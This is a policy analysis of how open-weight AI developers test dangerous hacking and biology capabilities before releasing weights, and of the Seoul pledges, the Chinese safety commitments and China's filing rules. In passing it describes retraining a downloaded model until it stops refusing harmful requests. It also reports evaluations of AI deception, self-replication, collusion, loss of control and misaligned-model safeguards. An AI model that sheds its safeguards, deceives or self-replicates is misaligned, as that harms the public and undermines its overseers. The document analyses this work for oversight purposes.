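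The researchers didn't retrain the Chinese models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But they also had little training data on hacking and used fairly simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it looks. METR, which evaluates AI models, noted that o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. Several of METR's suggestions therefore concerned the fourth test, on laboratory protocols, where o3 still scored below the experts.

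METR was one of several outside reviewers of the study's methods (METR, 2025). It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's table lists eight as implemented, perhaps because METR considered the ninth only partly addressed. In one of the substantial changes, OpenAI corrected a version of the protocol test that had overestimated the models' performance and reran every model on the new version.

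OpenAI limited the review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR made one material change at OpenAI's request, removing a comparison with an earlier draft of the paper, but says its conclusions stayed the same.

METR most wanted to know which results would count as "High". OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds set before it saw the results, but it did not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model was below "High". That conclusion was one reason OpenAI released the weights.

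According to Cisco's *How Safe Are gpt-oss Safeguard Models*, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard shortly after gpt-oss, as two open-weight models of the same sizes that classify content for safety. The original gpt-oss-120b was still OpenAI's newest general-purpose open-weight model in November 2026, so the company has had no stronger one to repeat the study on.

### What is known about Gemma and Muse Glimmer

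Wallace and colleagues cite Google's 2024 Gemma report as an example of the older approach, in which a developer estimates possible harm by measuring how often the released model refuses unsafe prompts. They consider this approach useful but incomplete.

Some figures on the newer Gemma 4 31B come from Meta, which included it when testing Muse Glimmer. The table gives Meta's results in per cent, taken from Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of the model card. Higher scores mean more knowledge or skill that could help someone do harm. The first three tests are from the set that OpenAI and SecureBio used for gpt-oss.

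| Test | Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Gemma 4 31B (Google) | Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 |
| Human pathogens | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 |
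| Errors in laboratory protocols | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 |

Among the three smaller models, Gemma scored highest on four of the six tests. Meta justifies releasing Muse Glimmer on the grounds that stronger open models already exist, much as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. But Meta reports no results for a copy retrained to be harmful, so these scores cover only half of what OpenAI set out to test.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets thresholds for cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and loss of control, meaning that an AI system escapes human direction. Muse Glimmer falls outside the framework's definition of "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, the larger model from which Meta derived it. Meta assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence", which produced the model card's "moderate or lower" ratings. Meta inferred the cybersecurity and loss-of-control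 ratings from Muse Spark's. For its methods, it refers readers to the report on Muse Spark, a model it had released as a hosted service.

Exempting a model because it is weak seems reasonable, since OpenAI's hacking results suggest that moderate further training does not make a weak model strong. But small models are also much easier to alter. Tse and colleagues observe that retraining and running the largest open models takes so much computing power that mainly well-resourced actors can do it. Far more people could alter Muse Glimmer on a home computer, and Meta could have tested a retrained copy fairly cheaply.

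### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August 2026 and said that it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. The company wrote in the *GLM-5.3* card that the model's hacking skill "developed faster than we expected" during training. It compared the model with Anthropic's Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 that lacks the usual safeguards against hacking and is available only to vetted organisations. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding known flaws in software but clearly worse at turning flaws into working attacks. Given six hours per task, Mythos 5 solved 247 of the ExploitGym tasks, almost twice as many as GLM-5.3.

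Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters on the day of the announcement that Z.ai intended to use the delay to complete its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. Selected security partners would use the model in controlled environments before others got access. Even after the release, Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. However, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

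Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders. It offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and published a list of those its models had already found. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including parts of the Linux operating system. Maintainers benefit if they can fix the flaws before attackers have the same tool.

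Gabriel Wagner, who researches AI governance at Concordia AI, told Reuters that to the best of his knowledge this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety to justify delaying the release of weights. Another company may have delayed a model for safety reasons without announcing it. Wagner also took the delay as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open weights. He is well placed to judge but isn't a distant observer, since Concordia AI and Z.ai published their joint guide three months later and he was among those who commented on it.

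Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.ai's launch page and warned that open models with hacking skills close to those of the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* includes some evidence against this. When American and British government testers examined Kimi K3 in July, it failed to run code of its own choosing on any of 41 targets, whereas the best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so on an average of 20. But Kimi K3 is a rather weak guide to GLM-5.3, which did much better on the same benchmark.

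The delay applied only to the weights of the largest model. While the vetted partners were still at work, Z.ai was selling access to GLM-5.3 through its coding subscriptions and its API. It also published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters that had been circulating under the name Ox Alpha. If Flash has similar hacking skills, its early release partly defeated the purpose of the delay. Flash may well lack them, though, since smaller models usually do worse on long technical tasks.

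Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 around 28 August, about two weeks after the announcement. Those two weeks included work by outside partners and work on safeguards. Z.ai described three protections to Reuters: software that screens risky requests, monitoring of what the model does, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. People who download the weights get only the last of these protections.

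Z.ai's model card omits the partners' work and specifies no result that would have stopped the release. Tse and colleagues return to the episode in one sentence of their guide, writing that the partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, that wider access and the API came next, and that Z.ai published the weights when the evaluations and preparations were complete. They don't say whether the partners received the weights or only used a hosted copy. This difference matters because the guide recommends that auditors of an open-weight model have full access to the weights, so that they can test altered versions.

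OpenAI's two questions would have been harder for Z.ai to answer. OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss barely advanced what open models could do, but by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was far ahead of Kimi K3 at building attacks. Z.ai had also more than doubled GLM-5.2's score for building attacks through further training alone, which is a warning about what an attacker could add the same way. OpenAI, with its seven-figure budget, had gained almost nothing in hacking by retraining gpt-oss. Few attackers have a developer's full resources, as Z.ai did, but the contrast suggests that a worst-case estimate depends a great deal on how hard the tester tries.

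### The Shanghai framework and its evaluations

China also has institutions that test for dangerous capabilities separately from the companies that build the models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025 and a second version in July 2026. The framework defines "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings that a model is getting close to them. Under it, a developer can release a model below the yellow line, in the "green zone", with ordinary precautions. A model above the yellow line needs stronger safeguards, and the developer should suspend the release of a model above the red line.

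An evaluator rates a model's risk by considering where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible. An ability that is acceptable in a monitored service can therefore be unacceptable in a model that anyone can download for free.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the laboratory's first full set of tests, which covered seven areas: hacking, biology and chemistry, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. According to the newsletter Import AI, the researchers tested about 20 models, including DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models.

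The researchers tested hacking with security questions and with exercises in which a model had to attack a system by itself. Nine exercises used real, publicly known flaws, and two required the model to get past a firewall that protects websites. The models did well on simple flaws and badly on those that needed several steps of reasoning, and none completed an attack from beginning to end. In biology, the best models were better than human experts at spotting errors in laboratory protocols and close to expert level at answering questions about fixing them. At about the same time, Wallace and colleagues also found that their model fell short of the experts on protocol questions.

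Shanghai AI Lab concluded in July 2025 that no model had crossed a red line. None had crossed even the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the green zone for deception and self-replication, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were not. The hacking results are now out of date. The next round, version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), used more complex hacking scenarios. It focused on five areas, leaving out biology and chemistry as well as collusion. It added tests of whether agents start to misbehave as they build up their own memory and tools, and tried countermeasures for the risks found.

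The laboratory's tests cover deception and self-replication, which none of the Chinese companies' model cards mention. But it tests models that companies have already released, so its results cannot delay their release. Testing could delay a release only if developers used the framework themselves.

The best evidence that one of them might do so is the guide that Tse and colleagues wrote as a companion to the Shanghai framework. Three of its eight contributors work for Z.ai, and none are from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI. The guide keeps the framework's coloured zones and adapts them to open weights. In the yellow zone, for example, a developer should open access in stages or restrict it to approved users, because it cannot rely on identity checks and filters after publishing the weights.

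Z.ai helped write the guide, but that is a weaker commitment than following it. Tse and colleagues cite the GLM-5.3 release as an example of choosing a release channel carefully, but they don't say which zone the model was in. They also call worst-case tests on maliciously retrained copies of a model "a necessary step for open-weight release", and neither they nor the model card report such a test of GLM-5.3. The guide appeared only in November, so it would be unfair to hold the August release to it. GLM-5.4, which Z.ai launched the same month as the guide and without weights, is a better case for checking whether the company follows its own advice.

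### Is a delay a safety test?

Suppose a car maker announced that it would hold back a new model for two weeks of brake testing, then put it on sale on schedule without publishing a stopping distance. Customers would have some reason for reassurance, because the company had spent time and money on the brakes, but they could not tell whether any test result would have stopped the sale.

GLM-5.3 is a similar case. Two weeks may be long enough, since OpenAI gave itself only slightly longer to act on its reviewers' recommendations. Z.ai was also willing to keep eager users waiting. The weak point is that it announced the approximate release date before the evaluation was over. It may have been ready to postpone the release if the partners found something alarming, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the criteria.

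Neither Z.ai nor OpenAI has published its thresholds, and METR criticized OpenAI for this. But OpenAI did publish information that outsiders can check. It named o3 as the model it compared against, reported how the altered copy of gpt-oss performed relative to it, and let METR publish its criticisms. Readers can infer that failure would have meant, roughly, an altered gpt-oss that clearly beat o3 in biology. They have no comparable way to work this out for GLM-5.3.

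The delay is better described as a precaution that may have included a test. It had some value regardless of what the partners found, because it gave defenders a short head start. But a head start does not make the published weights safer, and it should not count as evidence that the model passed any test.

Publishing exact criteria could in theory help attackers by showing them where a model is strongest, though Z.ai had already advertised its hacking scores. METR suggests that developers who are reluctant to publish their thresholds give them to outside reviewers before the evaluation begins. Z.ai's security partners could have been those reviewers. Z.ai has set no release date for GLM-5.4, so it could delay releasing the weights for as long as necessary after a bad result. But unless it tells someone outside the company what it is waiting for, outsiders won't know whether a spring release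 means that the model passed or that Z.ai no longer wanted to wait.

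## Voluntary commitments: the Seoul pledges and their Chinese counterpart

When Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 and then of GLM-5.4, outsiders couldn't know which test result would have stopped a release. More than two years earlier, when it was still called Zhipu, the company had promised to publish this kind of information. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. Signatories agree to state in advance which risks they would find intolerable and what they will do if a model comes close to them. Most large Western developers signed too, but Zhipu was the only leading Chinese developer to do so. Several of the others signed a Chinese counterpart seven months later.

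### The Seoul text

AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has the full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). None of the commitments' eight numbered clauses mentions models that anyone can download.

Under clause I, a company assesses a model's risks throughout its life, including before release. It should consider the setting in which people will use the model, and how well its protections reduce the risks from "foreseeable use and misuse". The developer of an open-weight model can foresee that someone will retrain a downloaded copy until it stops refusing harmful requests. A signatory that publishes weights should therefore do something like OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, although this is an inference from the clause, and a company could say that it never agreed to such a test.

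Under clause II, the company sets thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless it is reduced enough. The company explains how it chose the thresholds, gives examples of intolerable situations and checks how close its models are to the thresholds. It should also consult trusted outsiders, such as its home government. Clause III covers the protections that keep a model below the thresholds, and clause IV covers what the company does if a model reaches them. In the extreme case, a company that cannot keep the risks below its thresholds does not develop or release the model.

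A company might decide that a model is intolerable if it enables someone without training to produce a known virus, and then find that its new model comes close. If the company hosts the model, it can screen biology questions, verify who is asking, and conclude that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If it publishes the weights, others can run the model without these safeguards, and the same model may exceed the threshold. Applied strictly, clause IV would allow the company to sell access to this model but not to publish its weights.

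The remaining clauses are about keeping these promises. Companies undertake to keep improving their methods (V), assign responsibility and resources for the work (VI), report publicly on what they have done (VII) and explain how outsiders are involved (VIII). Clause VII makes an exception for information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. OpenAI could cite this exception for withholding its gpt-oss thresholds. But it also did not tell METR how it had chosen them, which is harder to reconcile with clause II.

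The signatories also affirm current good practices, including attacking their own models to look for severe threats (red-teaming) and reporting publicly what a model can do, where it fails and what people should not use it for. Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3 lists no limitations, so it falls short of this part of the pledge as well.

The commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a developer could try to avoid the commitments by arguing that none of its models has ever qualified. This would be harder for Z.ai to argue, since it advertised GLM-5.2 as comparable to Anthropic's closed models and GLM-5.3 as slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding known flaws. Mistral might have a stronger case.

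### Signatories, deadline and enforcement

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul pledges in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI and Zhipu. The UK government announced that companies "including from China and the UAE" had agreed not to release models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Zhipu was then the only Chinese signatory. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit.

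Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025: the chip maker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Baidu have never appeared on the list.

The signatories had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next AI summit, in France. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. MiniMax and 01.AI therefore signed three days before their frameworks were due.

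No regulator supervises the commitments, and a company that breaks them faces no penalty. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said that governments would have to back them with regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post from the same period, complained that people noticed which companies had safety plans but almost entirely ignored what the plans contained and whether the companies followed them.

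### Who has published a framework

Outsiders can easily check the promise to publish. METR, which proposed such policies in 2023, lists them in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. As of the December 2025 version, twelve signatories had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR lists two borderline cases separately. IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices.

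If IBM and Samsung count as failures, eight of the 20 signatories missed the target, the same number that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives. The eight include all three Chinese signatories and five of the other 17, but three companies are too few to prove much about China. All of the six on METR's list except Inflection AI have also published weights. A framework may lead to a decision not to release a model, which hurts a company that wins customers through downloads. But Meta, Google and Nvidia also publish weights, and they have written frameworks.

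Little changed in 2026 for the companies in this comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June, lists Z.ai and Mistral as signatories without a published framework. In August, The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reported that Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and had not answered questions. The guide to open-weight risk that Z.ai helped write in November does not commit the company to any threshold.

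In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they consider natural for a young field. More seriously, they found that the commitments are often too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it kept its word.

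### What the frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Meta mean for open weights

Of the three, OpenAI has applied its framework, the Preparedness Framework, to an open-weight model in the most demanding way. The value of its worst-case test of gpt-oss depends on whether the Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the results, can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's leadership can overrule the group, and recommends removing that power. It also notes that OpenAI has no written requirement to notify anyone outside the company when something goes wrong.

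Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aims to share information with the authorities if a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". If the model is hosted, the company may still be able to restrict access after such a warning. For an open model like Gemma, the warning is useful mainly if Google assesses the model before publishing the weights, because afterwards the authorities can only prepare for the consequences.

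Meta's framework has changed the most. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) credited Meta with the only thresholds based on the harm a model could lead to rather than its test scores, but judged that Meta had set the trigger for protective measures too high. The second version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, covers more risks and describes in more detail how Meta identifies them. Meta also promises to publish a specification of how its models should behave, including when they should refuse and whether they accept being shut down, and to report how well they follow it.

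For people who download Meta's models, the framework's scope matters more than these additions. Muse Glimmer falls outside it, while the much larger Muse Spark Open had to meet release criteria that Meta derived from it. Meta has therefore promised the least for the models that most people can run and alter.

### The Chinese AI Safety Commitments

In December 2024 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance issued its own pledges, drafted by CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) provides an English translation and lists the first 17 signatories under their legal names. They include Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek (which the translator calls "DeepQuest"), Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, but not Moonshot AI.

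Companies make six commitments: to set up a safety team with a responsible leader, test models before releasing or updating them, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be open about their models, and research the risks of new applications such as agents.

Singer finds that the Chinese commitments strongly resemble the Seoul commitments, including passages of identical wording, and thinks Seoul directly inspired them. Companies at Seoul agreed to report a model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and the Chinese signatories agreed to give clear information about a model's "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". Both texts also include red-teaming and a promise to develop AI that helps with the world's most pressing problems.

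But nearly all of these parallels are with Seoul's list of good practices. The eight numbered clauses, which contain the thresholds and the promise not to release, have almost no Chinese equivalent. The closest is an undertaking to "define realistic safety risk baselines", with no duty to publish them or to act when a model crosses one. Singer also notes this difference and suggests that Beijing may have thought red lines too restrictive when it wanted to reassure the technology industry after an earlier crackdown.

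The testing promises also differ, although both use the term "red-teaming". Seoul signatories promise to look for "severe and novel threats". The Chinese text gives priority to a model's understanding, reasoning and decisions, and to its performance in fields such as education, health care, finance and law. Such tests could help a hospital by showing that a model gives wrong doses, but they would not show whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

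The Chinese text is better suited to open weights in one respect, because companies promise "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" and the Seoul pledges contain nothing comparable. However, the text does not define "appropriate", so a licence condition might satisfy the promise just as a worst-case test would.

Unlike the Seoul pledges, the Chinese pledges come from an alliance guided by China's industry ministry. According to Singer, an earlier pledge by the alliance, from 2019 and 2020, became a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that sign may therefore expect the current pledges to become regulation too.

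### Compliance with the Chinese commitments

By January 2026, 22 companies had signed, according to CAICT's report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). Eighteen of them had disclosed in July 2025 what they were doing under each of the six headings, and CAICT published the disclosures on a website. That is a larger share than reported under the Seoul pledges, but the Chinese requirement was easier to meet. The companies described their own practices under headings CAICT had drafted, and none of them had to name a threshold.

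In the same report, CAICT uses Alibaba's rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property to illustrate how companies draw basic safety lines. For criteria on frontier risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, it uses OpenAI as the example. CAICT would have had good reason to cite a Chinese company's criteria if any had been published.

The promise of openness is easier to check against the developers' own documents. Signatories agree to inform the public of potential risks "through model documentation, service agreements, or others". Z.ai and Alibaba both signed, but the model cards for GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 contain almost nothing about risks to the public. The wording allows the companies to put this information elsewhere, and they may have done so on CAICT's website or in the terms of their hosted services. But someone who downloads the weights from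 Hugging Face will probably read only the card.

In July 2025 a group of Chinese research institutions issued an expanded version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (Secrss, 2025). The Secrss page reposts CAICT's announcement and has the text in Chinese and English. The framework adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and extends the sixth so that companies assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk areas. This brings it closer to the Seoul pledges, though it still has no risk thresholds. CAICT said it would follow up with testing and further disclosure.

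AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. That may mean less than it seems, because the institutions launched the framework themselves and CAICT spoke of working with the companies that had already signed. The article also makes a stronger criticism, that compliance with the Seoul commitments is patchy everywhere and no Chinese signatory has complied.

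CAICT has done some of the testing it promised, assessing 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. The newsletter also relays CAICT's observation that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws and values. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, similarly reports that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. On that view, the voluntary pledges matter less to them than their legal duties.

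The table lists the two pledges alongside the grades for safety frameworks that the Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers gave in July 2026. Grades run from A (best) to F (fail).

| Developer | Seoul commitments | Own framework | Chinese commitments (first signatories) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Signed, May 2024 | None by August 2026 | Signed | D- |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | None by June 2026 | Signed | F |
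| Alibaba | Not signed | None by June 2026 | Signed | D- |
| Moonshot AI | Not signed | None by December 2025 | Not on the list | Not graded |
| OpenAI | Signed, May 2024 | Published | Not applicable | C+ |
| Google | Signed, May 2024 | Published | Not applicable | C |
| Meta | Signed, May 2024 | Published | Not applicable | C- |
| Mistral | Signed, May 2024 | None by June 2026 | Not applicable | F |

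Z.ai signed at Seoul and Alibaba did not, but they have the same grade. The same is true of Mistral, which signed, and DeepSeek, which did not. The grades are averages of expert opinion, and the institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so small differences mean little. Still, among companies that published no framework, the reviewers evidently gave no credit for signing.

### Does a commitment change what a company does?

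A company can fail to keep a promise, or act without having made one. A promise is still useful if it makes the company more likely to act, or if it lets others notice when the company doesn't.

Z.ai and Mistral both promised a framework and did not publish one, but they otherwise behaved differently. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The company also delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights to allow for safety tests. It seems to take safety seriously, but a published framework would have let outsiders judge whether those tests could have stopped the release.

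Mistral didn't answer the survey. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" and argues that AI's influence on how people think and vote is a more pressing danger. This is a respectable position, but it gives Mistral little reason to write a framework about severe risks, and it is unclear why the company signed a pledge to write one. It may have expected signing to have few consequences. Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is tied to legal obligations and may be harder to ignore.

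Tencent did not sign the Seoul commitments, but it reported tests of Hy4's hacking and biology skills before it published the weights. Signatories commit to this kind of assessment in Clause I, yet Z.ai, which did sign, has reported nothing on biology for GLM-5.3. DeepSeek, another non-signatory, published a long evaluation of R1 in *Nature*, but the Future of Life Institute gave the company a failing grade on risk assessment. The institute assesses each company's current flagship, which for DeepSeek was V3.2, and gives much weight to tests for dangerous capabilities, whereas the R1 evaluation mostly covered refusals and jailbreaks.

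DeepSeek tested one model thoroughly, at a journal's prompting, but had no obligation to do the same for the next. A company that had published a safety framework would at least have to explain why it stopped such testing.

Moonshot AI is not on the Seoul list of signatories and was not an original signatory of the Chinese commitments, though it may be one of the five companies that joined the Chinese list later. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 before its weights were released, but this is weak evidence of a voluntary safety practice, because the model was already available as a hosted service and the testers may have needed only an account from Moonshot AI.

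The developers that did publish frameworks have since revised them, some repeatedly. Anthropic, which does not publish the weights of its Claude models, has the longest record of revisions. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.0 replaced binding promises, including one to pause, with recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not commit to following on its own. The institute finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges to pause, and that some of the four companies now make restraint depend on what competitors do.

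Such changes can reasonably be defended. The Seoul signatories said their approaches might evolve, as long as they publicly explained the reasons. Companies writing frameworks in 2023 could not anticipate the models of 2026, and a company that never edits its framework may not be using it. Waiting for competitors can also be rational. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a careful company that holds back loses a lot and does little to protect the public.

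Clause IV has no exception for competitors. An intolerable risk remains intolerable after a rival's release, because that release does not make the model any less able to help an attacker. OpenAI and Meta defended gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer partly by pointing to existing open models. If every developer argues this way, no developer's threshold will ever apply.

The timing of revisions also matters. If a company rewrites a threshold long before any model gets near it, the change may well reflect better science, but if it does so just as a model arrives, the framework was probably never going to stop a release. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the watchdog group the Midas Project, argues that the second pattern is common. Its main example is GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI classed as "High" in cybersecurity. The group maintains that this rating should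 have triggered safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, and that OpenAI got around the requirement.

GPT-5.3-Codex was a hosted model, so if the critics are right, OpenAI could still add the safeguards later. A developer that loosens its framework and then publishes weights cannot add safeguards to copies that others have already downloaded.

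## Disclosure required by law in China, the European Union and the United States

A Chinese developer that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must first test it and report the results to a government regulator, whereas companies can break voluntary pledges without penalty. Alibaba's cloud business and DeepSeek helped draft the national standard for these tests. Alibaba's model card for Qwen3.8 contains no safety results, and the company is not required to share them with people who download the model.

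### The Chinese filing system

China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which have been in force since August 2023 and cover services for the public in mainland China. If a service has "public opinion or social mobilization attributes" (MLex's translation), the provider must assess the service's security and file the service through the local internet regulator. In practice, this includes general chatbots. By 30 June 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, had registered 439 services, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). Local offices had recorded another 233 applications that use a registered model.

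The tests follow the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but regulators use it in the filing process, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to register.

A provider first takes a random sample from each source of training data, such as a website or a data supplier, and rejects the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It samples again after collecting the data, then filters what remains. After training, at least 90 per cent of the model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The model must also refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others.

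The drafters define a model's output as what it produces before any further processing. A provider therefore shouldn't be able to reach 90 per cent by adding a filter to a model that would otherwise fall short. This makes the result quite relevant to open weights, because it measures protections that remain in a downloaded copy, provided the company publishes the version it tested.

The 31 risks are mostly about content. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated both the standard and its 2024 forerunner, some risks in the earlier text are common to all countries, such as biased algorithms, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Others are specific to China, such as how a model answers questions about the country's political system and history. Asia Society reports that Chinese regulators still concentrate on information control and pay little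 attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse. A model that can develop attacks on a web browser, as GLM-5.2 did for CAISI's testers, could probably still pass.

Very little of this becomes public. The regulator periodically publishes the names of registered services. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2025) records the notice for September and October 2025. A customer can learn that a chatbot has passed, but not its score or which questions it got wrong. CSET questions how strictly the authorities can enforce the standard's tougher requirements when Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly.

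### Does the filing cover a release of weights?

A Chinese start-up that uploads a model to Hugging Face but runs no app or API seems to have no duty to file. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies that develop generative AI without providing a service to the mainland public, and the national standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface. Uploading weights does not appear to count as providing such a service, because the weights generate nothing until someone runs them.

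The exemption isn't entirely secure. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) notes that the rules do not define use by the public in China, and expects regulators to decide case by case. Read broadly, the rules could cover a model that millions of Chinese users run on their own computers.

The question matters less for the four Chinese developers in this comparison, because they all run their own chatbots or hosted services and have to file any that they open to the Chinese public. But the filing applies to the service, and someone outside China who downloads the weights has no way to check whether they match the model behind the registered chatbot.

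### The debate over restricting open weights

For most of 2026, the Chinese government appeared to favour open releases. At the World AI Conference in July, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", but in the same speech he asked for stronger risk awareness and control. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) sees a tension between these aims that Beijing has not resolved.

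Webster considers several risks that might change officials' minds. He doubts that they fear dissidents using downloaded models, because anyone trying to reach a large audience online would still face identity checks and surveillance. He finds it more plausible that hacking or biological weapons would lead to restrictions, though he notes that officials could require better safeguards instead of banning releases. They may also believe they have time, since the Americans will probably encounter any new danger first. This last argument weakens as the gap between open and closed models narrows. In July Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told the *South China Morning Post* that China might decide such models are too dangerous to release, especially in open form (Shen, 2026, *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*).

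Reuters had meanwhile reported that the Ministry of Commerce was meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* treats the meetings as a sensible first step towards restrictions, but not as proof that restrictions were coming. At the July conference, laboratory leaders told Asia Society's contributors that they felt no government pressure to close their weights.

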